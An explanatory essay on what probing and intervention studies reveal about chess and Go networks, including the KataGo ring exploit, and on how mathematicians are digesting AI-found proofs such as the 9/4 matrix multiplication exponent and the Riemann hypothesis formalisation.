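One of the human concepts that Thomas McGrath and his colleagues looked for in AlphaZero's network was king safety. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how they probed for it:

1. They chose a number to stand for king safety. Stockfish 8, an old version with an evaluation formula written by people, calculates one for any position.
2. They took positions from human games, ran each one through AlphaZero's network, and recorded the 16,384 activations in one layer.
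3. Using 100,000 of these positions, they gave each activation a weight so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to Stockfish's number. A penalty on the total size of the weights kept most of them at zero.
4. They tested the weights on 30,000 other positions.
5. They repeated this for every layer, and for versions of the network saved at different points in training.

The result is a score called r²:

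r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

Suppose four test positions have king-safety numbers of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the probe predicts 15, 20, 25 and 40. Its squared errors add up to 50. Guessing the average, 25, for every position would give 500, so r² is 1 − 50/500, or 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0.

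The researchers also fitted probes to the raw description of the board, before the network had processed it. That description already contains all the information about the position, so the layers can't add any, but they can rearrange it so that a simple weighted sum recovers king safety. If a probe does much better on a layer than on the raw board, the network has done some of the calculation itself.

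This doesn't prove that the network uses king safety to choose its moves. The probe may not even have found king safety. For example, kings with three pawns in front of them are usually safe, so a probe that detected only the pawns would score fairly well. To rule this out, researchers would have to change king safety alone, which is hard because chess concepts are so closely linked. If a queen is shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

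A low score is ambiguous too. The network might mark an endangered queen with an activation on whichever square the queen occupies. The penalty on weights would limit the probe to the squares where players most often lose their queens, so it would miss endangered queens that the network had marked on other squares.

### What AlphaZero's network learned, and when

AlphaZero's training lasted a million steps. For the first 16,000, probes could hardly predict Stockfish 8's overall evaluation from the network. By step 64,000, their predictions had an r² above 0.75 in layer 10 of 20. Probes could detect many other concepts from around step 32,000, and a second training run gave very similar results.

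McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations from human concepts. Material helped first, from about training step 16,000, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. When they used only the counts of each type of piece, the implied piece values settled close to the ones beginners learn.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, compared games between early versions before he saw any of these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, the versions from steps 32,000 and 64,000 differed mainly in king safety, and the version from step 128,000 was much better at judging which attacks would work. This supports the probe results, because Kramnik saw only the moves and also concluded that the network learned about material before king safety.

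Different concepts also appear in different parts of the network. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate become more accurate throughout the network. Probes for threats in general are most accurate in an early layer and much less accurate after it, either because later layers no longer use the information or because they store it in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Probes could not read several concepts involving pawns at any layer.

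The probes' errors could also be informative. In 12 of the worst errors, the probe for Stockfish 8's evaluation rated White's position much too highly, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because the engine's search will find them, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, applied probing to Stockfish, which has used a network since version 12. Stockfish allowed an unusually good comparison because it could still run its old formula, a sum of 13 concepts such as material, mobility and king safety. They fitted a weighted sum of these concepts to the network's evaluations and estimated how much each concept contributed in the old formula and in the network. They found that the network could detect certain threats without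 any search. A weighted sum is easy to read, but it explains the network only to the extent that its results match the network's evaluations.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without its tree search and found that it represents future moves in some positions. A network that only matched patterns on the current board wouldn't need to do this. Leela's network has 15 layers, and each of the 64 squares has its own activations in every layer.

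Researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that a chess network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its activations for the h4 square should affect that choice, even though the knight never moves there.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice. They ran the network on the changed board and copied the activations of a single square into its calculation for the original board. In layer 10, copying the square where White's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. The equivalent cut was only to about 37% when they copied the most influential square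 with no obvious role in each puzzle.

They then looked for how this information reaches the first move. The network has 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares, and each head has a number for every pair of squares that controls how much passes. One head often passed information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe also predicted with 92% accuracy where White's second move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

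These experiments provide stronger evidence than probing alone, because changing something inside the network changed its choice. But the experiments used only difficult puzzles that the network solves, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also didn't work out the exact procedure the network uses to look ahead.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar signs of look-ahead for White's third and fourth moves, though the signal for the fourth was weak. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the network seems to compare lines instead of following only one. Cruz says the results can't establish whether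 this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Right answers that don't survive

Researchers who find look-ahead in a network can't assume that it determines the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped calculating after each layer. Most of the layers play badly. In a tournament between them, layer 10 rated 1082 and the full network rated 2268. But the researchers found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the right move and the full network chose a wrong one.

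The network showed the same signs of look-ahead in these puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had found, but anyone who predicted its move from its look-ahead alone would have been wrong every time. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe play. They used Stockfish 8's concepts to measure how each layer's preferred moves would change king safety and threats, and found that the late layers did favour safety. They then shifted the activations in layer 13 to make the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

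This is good evidence that something like caution affects the network's choices. Caution may not be the whole explanation, because the same shift let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are also right more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so the shift might make the network a worse player overall. With enough search, the complete engine finds these moves anyway.

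### Whether human concepts fade in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that a chess network becomes less human in its deeper layers. They probed an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without search, looking for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to chase away). In layers 2 to 5, the probes detected whether a concept was present with 70–85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had fallen to 50–65%, which isn't much better than guessing if half the positions contain the concept.

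Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes fitted to ordinary chess were less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions that experts chose to illustrate the same six concepts. The researchers put the drop at 10–20%, but across their 18 comparisons it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. With their most accurate type of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for centre control.

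The researchers conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on concepts. This is plausible, since the network's play also drops closer to amateur level in Chess960. But the result may be partly due to the probes. A probe fitted to ordinary positions can pick up their incidental features, such as where the rooks usually stand, and then fail in Chess960 even if the network represents outposts the same way as before. Probes fitted only to Chess960 gave mixed results, and 240 positions are very few for fitting them.

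The fading with depth may occur because the network has already used the information. McGrath and colleagues suggested this after seeing some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers. The last layers have to produce a move, which doesn't require a full description of the board.

Monroe and colleagues searched for concepts in Maia-3, a network that predicts human chess moves, without listing the concepts in advance. They trained a second model to break the network's activations into 8,192 features, then looked at the positions and squares where each feature was most active. Many features matched familiar tactics such as forks and pins, and were most active on the squares involved. Others made sense only once the researchers could see which square had triggered them. Because Maia-3 predicts human moves, it is unsurprising that it contains human ideas. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

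The researchers looked less closely at the network they had built for Leela. In one of its attention heads, the links between squares resembled the moves of many types of piece early in the game, and mainly king moves near the end. This fits what players learn, which is to protect the king in the opening and use it actively in the endgame.

### The weakness in KataGo

KataGo, the superhuman Go program that other researchers use to score professionals' moves, has a weakness that people can understand without looking inside the program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found it by training another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and could query KataGo's network about any position.

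The researchers' program at first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a rule that prevented this, and their program lost the next 1,000 games. They then trained another program against the improved KataGo. The new program won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

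The new attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is usually above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The attacking program is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the program's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other people have since used the trick against several other Go programs.

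Pelrine could explain the idea and use it in new games, but did not invent it. Many amateurs and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before their program did. People easily learned what they had failed to discover, probably because Go players already understood how to surround and capture a group and only had to learn that KataGo misjudges rings. Pelrine is much better than a typical club player, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that even novices can easily be taught to defend against the attack.

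KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. The researchers then trained new attackers. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, training KataGo and the attacker against each other for nine rounds.

| KataGo network | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
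| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table can't show which defence is best, but none of the defences solved the problem. The new attackers mostly varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a human defender, but the retrained networks failed to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack on the December 2023 network that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and it won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps.

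Nobody knows exactly why KataGo misjudges the ring. Wang and colleagues compared a board with a ring to an almost identical board without one, and traced the difference to a small part of layer 26. Tseng and colleagues suspected the type of network KataGo uses, so they trained a professional-level program with a different type, but it was vulnerable to the same trick. They now think self-play is the likely cause, because a program that plays only itself always faces an opponent with the same weakness.

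So a player can understand the flaw well enough to win with it and still know very little about why KataGo is so strong. The flaw can be described in a sentence and demonstrated in a few games. KataGo's strength comes from good judgement in a huge variety of positions, which nobody has been able to describe so briefly.

### How much of the skill these findings explain

The chess studies leave out search, which is much of what makes the engines superhuman. Without it, the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied rates just over 2600 on Lichess, which is strong but not superhuman.

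Even a complete list of the network's concepts might not make an engine's moves much easier to follow. Until version 12, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that anyone could read, and it was far stronger than any human because it could apply that formula to so many positions. Replacing the formula with a network initially added about 80 Elo points, or an expected score of 0.61 against the old version. A player could have learned every term in the old formula and still not understood why the engine chose a particular move.

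The r² of 0.75 measures how well researchers can recover Stockfish 8's evaluation from AlphaZero's network, not how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they can explain. Even if they could recover that evaluation perfectly, the network might still contain a great deal that Stockfish's formula doesn't. A better test would be to build a player using only the concepts that researchers can name, give it the same search, and measure how much weaker it is than AlphaZero.

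Probes can't find concepts that people lack, because someone has to define each concept before looking for it. McGrath and colleagues used the terms of Stockfish's formula and 116 definitions of their own. If AlphaZero has an unknown idea that tends to occur together with king safety, a probe for king safety may pick it up, and the researchers will mistake it for the familiar concept.

The same team also split AlphaZero's activations into 36 patterns per layer without using predefined concepts. They recognised some of these patterns, including one for the number of opposing pieces that can reach each square. Most patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. Some may be ideas that people don't have, but others could be meaningless results of using the wrong number of patterns. The concepts that DeepMind later tried to teach four grandmasters also came from a search without human labels,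 and even the researchers found them hard to describe.

Human concepts are more useful for finding what a network lacks than for recognising good ideas that only the network has. Go players know what a ring of stones is and when it is in danger, so they can check whether a program judges it correctly without playing as well as KataGo. To recognise a good idea that only the network has, a researcher would need some way to tell it apart from a meaningless pattern, and being a strong player would probably help much more here.

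## Whether mathematicians can follow proofs found by AI

A researcher who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a chess network has trouble telling whether it is an idea or an accident. Proofs are easier to study because a proof has to include the reasons for its result. In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved many theorems that experts had worked on for decades without success, so we can ask how long those experts needed to learn the proofs they had been unable to find.

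OpenAI released the largest batch, 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, on the night of 6 October. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicted the next day that his field would need a while to process them (Fortnow (2026), *Open No More*). Eleven days later his co-blogger Bill Gasarch wrote that most of the papers, and perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read (Gasarch (2026), *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). According to Xie (2026), *What the Machine Invented*, part of the difficulty is that some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages, and a reader may have to trace dependencies across many sections to find the central idea.

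### A faster way to multiply matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly takes about n^2.81 operations, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. Theorists write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. By 2024 they had proved that ω is at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2.

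OpenAI's October preprint proved that ω is at most 9/4. Under this bound, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 for the previous record and 8 for the textbook method. The argument takes only 13 pages, but it proves that fast methods exist without giving one.

Readers filled that gap within weeks. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an elementary proof with explicit formulas in the style of Strassen's. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) followed three weeks after the release. The original proof covered only complex numbers, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. That paper also showed that this kind of argument can't go below 9/4, according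 to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). In November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) replaced part of the original proof with a variant of an older tool.

Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, isolated the main new idea and traced the obstacle it removes back to 1987. That year Strassen studied an expression made of two small matrix products that share an index. If he could have merged them into one larger product, he would have obtained

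ω ≤ 3 log(q + 1) / log(2q),

where q is the size of the small products. With q = 3 this gives about 2.32. But the shared index behaves like a row number in one product and a column number in the other, so the merger fails. Strassen worked around the problem and got 2.479. Li describes the next three decades of improvements as a continued fight against the same obstacle.

OpenAI's preprints contain a way to merge such products after all, with extra computation that becomes negligible for very large matrices. Li calls it the untwisting lemma and proves it with a short trick. Each piece of the calculation has two labels, j and k, and Li multiplies it by λ^((j + k − c)²), where λ is a small number. If λ is 0.1, a piece whose labels add up to c keeps its full size, one whose sum is off by 1 shrinks to a tenth, and one whose sum is off by 2 shrinks to a ten-thousandth. As λ approaches zero, only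 the pieces with j + k = c remain. Each product gets its own value of c, which separates the remaining pieces so that they no longer conflict in the shared index.

The factor is also easy to apply. The exponent expands to (j + k)² − 2cj − 2ck + c², and each term depends on at most one of j, k and j + k, so one can rescale the two inputs and the output separately. Li points out that this is a lopsided version of the method Strassen invented in 1987.

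Li then applied the lemma to Strassen's original expression and got 2.322 in a few lines, which beats everything people had achieved before 2026. OpenAI's preprints had mainly used other expressions, so Li had extended the idea as well as explained it. Li's note appeared on 4 November, 29 days after the release. Mathematicians took about a month to learn an idea they had failed to find for 39 years. Some of them may have used AI to get through the proof, which would make their speed less impressive as a human achievement but wouldn't make their explanations any worse.

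On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can beat 9/4, so ω is exactly 2.25. The proof takes 111 pages and relies on other papers released the same day. The strategy, as Maier outlines it, is to show that if a faster method existed, one could use it repeatedly to compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. Six days after the release, Maier knew of no public assessment by a specialist, but that is too soon to call the proof unreadable. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch admits that he had never considered that someone might prove 2.25 optimal.

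### A theorem that a specialist used before reading its proof

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that on a polytope with n faces in d dimensions, one can walk from any corner to any other along at most n − d edges. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope on which some walks need about 5% more edges than Hirsch's limit. Researchers then asked whether the number of edges needed is at least bounded by some polynomial in n and d. OpenAI's model proved in November that it isn't. The paper is 57 pages long, and six days later nobody outside the company had reported checking it by hand (Faisal (2026), *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*).

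When writing *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts hadn't looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. The theorem's statement alone still taught Huiberts something new about the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimisation problems by moving from corner to corner. It implies that a simplex method that visits only exact corners can't be fast on every problem. Huiberts and co-authors had already shown that a version which slightly shifts the faces is fast, so the shifts provably help.

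Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010. He heard of the disproof from Jesús De Loera, who is planning an online seminar to study it (Kalai (2026), *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*). The participants will have to understand the polytopes in the proof through the argument that constructs them, because the polytopes are too large to examine directly. An AI told Huiberts that the smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits.

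### Five pages on the invariant subspace problem

A linear transformation of ordinary space may stretch and turn most vectors but still map some lines or planes into themselves. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, at least one line always maps into itself (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). With infinitely many dimensions, this can fail. For example, if we shift every sequence (a, b, c, …) to (0, a, b, …), no line maps into itself, but the set of all sequences that begin with 0 does, because every shifted sequence begins with 0. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded transformation of this kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

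Anthropic's model Claude found a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. The paper, released on 2 December, is five pages long (Antipov 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*). Anthropic researchers read it, confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and within four days an outside group had re-run the Lean proof with three checkers (Go Check Yourself 2026, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*). So some people have understood the argument at least well enough to edit it, but they work for the company that built the model, and we don't know how long they took.

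Outside specialists should be able to read the five-page paper quickly, but a paper that short can leave a lot out. The Lean version depends on 55,855 definitions and theorems, though most are probably standard background. No simpler account had appeared by 6 December.

### Certainty without understanding

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its checker accepts a step in a proof only if the step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on why anyone took the step, so it works the same way for 17 million lines as for 17. Lean proofs are closely related to programs, which anyone can run without understanding how they work. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) discusses the link between proofs and programs.

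People still have to check the statement, though reading it is far less work than reading its proof. If someone defined an even number as a number divisible by 1, Lean would confirm that 7 is even. Gasarch worries about less obvious mistakes of this sort, where Lean verifies a different theorem from the one people had in mind.

The most extreme example is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that several independent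 checkers accepted the proof.

Alpöge first said the written version of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more than 250,000 pages long, then said this was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 (Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). At 20 pages a day, reading it would take more than eight years. As with an endgame table, a program can easily confirm the proof, but it is too large for a person to take in.

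The proof may still be easier to explain than the table. One number theorist says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so it presumably contains ideas that specialists would recognise. Alpöge himself suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Torres also describes a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that appeared on the same day. A person could read that draft, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

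Even before AI, mathematicians sometimes checked proofs without understanding them. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student he spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, but "had nothing" when his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He never fully understood some other famous theorems, even after hearing their authors give talks.

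When a person and an AI disagree and there is no formal check, the person may be the one who is wrong. Suppose a physicist and an AI get different answers to the same long calculation, and the physicist rechecks her work and finds a slip. She would have recognised a correction she hadn't made herself. That would be a fairly easy form of learning, since the disagreement gives her a reason to look for a mistake and she already knows how to do the calculation.

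AI makes such mistakes too. In October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

### Whether discoveries will be stranded

In the Asimov Press essay on the legibility problem, the computational biologist Matthew Carter warns that AI may produce scientific knowledge that people can't understand. He thinks the main danger is that discoveries will be "effectively stranded" in more output than any human institution can absorb. They might also use concepts that don't correspond to ours. The 2026 proofs provide more evidence of the first problem than of the second.

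Specialists recognised the obstacle that the matrix multiplication proof removed and soon restated its main idea in their own terms. Xie had an AI read 38 of the 372 problem families and identify the techniques that made each proof work. The proofs repeatedly applied established methods in new settings, and none of the families contained a new theory on the scale of the largest ones of recent decades. This evidence is limited because an AI did much of the reading, and an idea with no human precedent might be the hardest kind for it to describe. But within weeks, Xie also used a lemma from one manuscript to prove a further theorem.

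The volume of proofs looks like the more serious problem. Several groups of specialists wrote up the same matrix multiplication result, which is among the most famous in the collection. Nothing suggests that the other 371 problems got similar attention. A useful lemma on page 150 of an obscure manuscript could easily go unread for years. In the satire *Why are we even doing all this?*, the physicist Gambhir (2026) compares the release to Jorge Luis Borges's library of every possible book, as Carter does with AI science in general.

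Carter proposes a "translation layer" of AI systems that explain discoveries instead of making them. Mathematicians have started to use something like this. Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, a famous problem in complexity theory, and found that Claude wrote better than OpenAI's model. Nobody has measured whether readers learn more from the rewritten version.

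People can also explain the proofs that AI helps find. In August four mathematicians disproved the HRT conjecture, that a fading wave can never be cancelled out by finitely many copies of itself shifted in time and pitch. AI helped them find the strategy, but they wrote the final arguments by hand and included a readable overview. Terence Tao, who had once tried the problem briefly without much progress, published a partial explanation of the counterexample within a week of the paper's appearance (Tao (2026), *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*). Mathematicians would probably write more such explanations if they got credit for them, as Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof*.

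Carter also writes that discoveries nobody can interpret can't be put to use, which seems too strong. His own example, metformin, is a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. Huiberts likewise drew conclusions from the Hirsch result without reading its proof. A theorem is especially easy to use this way, because a correct proof guarantees that it holds in every case, while a drug that nobody understands may have surprising effects.

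But a Lean certificate is little help unless people understand the statement it certifies. They did in these cases because they had posed the questions themselves, often decades earlier. An AI that chose its own questions might prove theorems whose statements no one understood.

### Specialists, other mathematicians and chess players

Li and the others who re-proved the matrix result were mostly specialists who already knew the obstacle. An ordinary mathematician, say a geometer who has never worked with matrix exponents, would have to learn the background first. She can now start from the specialists' accounts, which weren't available in early October. We can't tell from the reactions above how much she would understand.

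A mathematician might learn the idea of a proof without being able to check it. Gasarch (2026), *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, gives an example about how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours aren't enough. OpenAI's model proved that five aren't enough either. It showed that any painting with five colours could be turned into a better-behaved kind of painting, and that no such painting exists. Gasarch had assumed it had found a bigger network. He explained the proof in two sentences five days after its release. A mathematician from another field can follow that outline but would have to trust that both steps are correct.

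An AI model disproved most versions of the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture with a formula that fits in a social media post (Enikos' *AI και Μαθηματικά* (2026)). The conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test involving derivatives, another polynomial map can undo it. An undergraduate could check the counterexample by calculating the derivatives and finding two inputs with the same output, and still have no idea why the formula works or how anyone would think of it.

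Chess engines give a learner much less to work with than proofs do. A proof must justify every step and can cite theorems readers already know. An engine that rates a quiet pawn push 90 centipawns above the alternatives gives only that number and one line of play. That line covers one defence out of trillions, while the 13-page matrix proof covers matrices of every size. Language models also learn mathematics largely from human writing, so they start with our vocabulary, whereas AlphaZero learned chess only from its own games.

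These proofs may be easier to follow than most in mathematics. OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, and those may have been the ones with shorter proofs. A proof also leaves out how its author found it, so readers usually can't tell which dead ends came first. OpenAI did release abridged versions of the model's reasoning for some of the problems. Most human proofs also omit the reasoning that led to them, and this rarely stops people from using them.

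A club chess player would be in a similar position to a mathematician reading a proof found by AI if her engine could produce an explanation for a pawn push that covered every possible reply. For most quiet moves, nobody knows whether such an explanation exists that is short enough to read.
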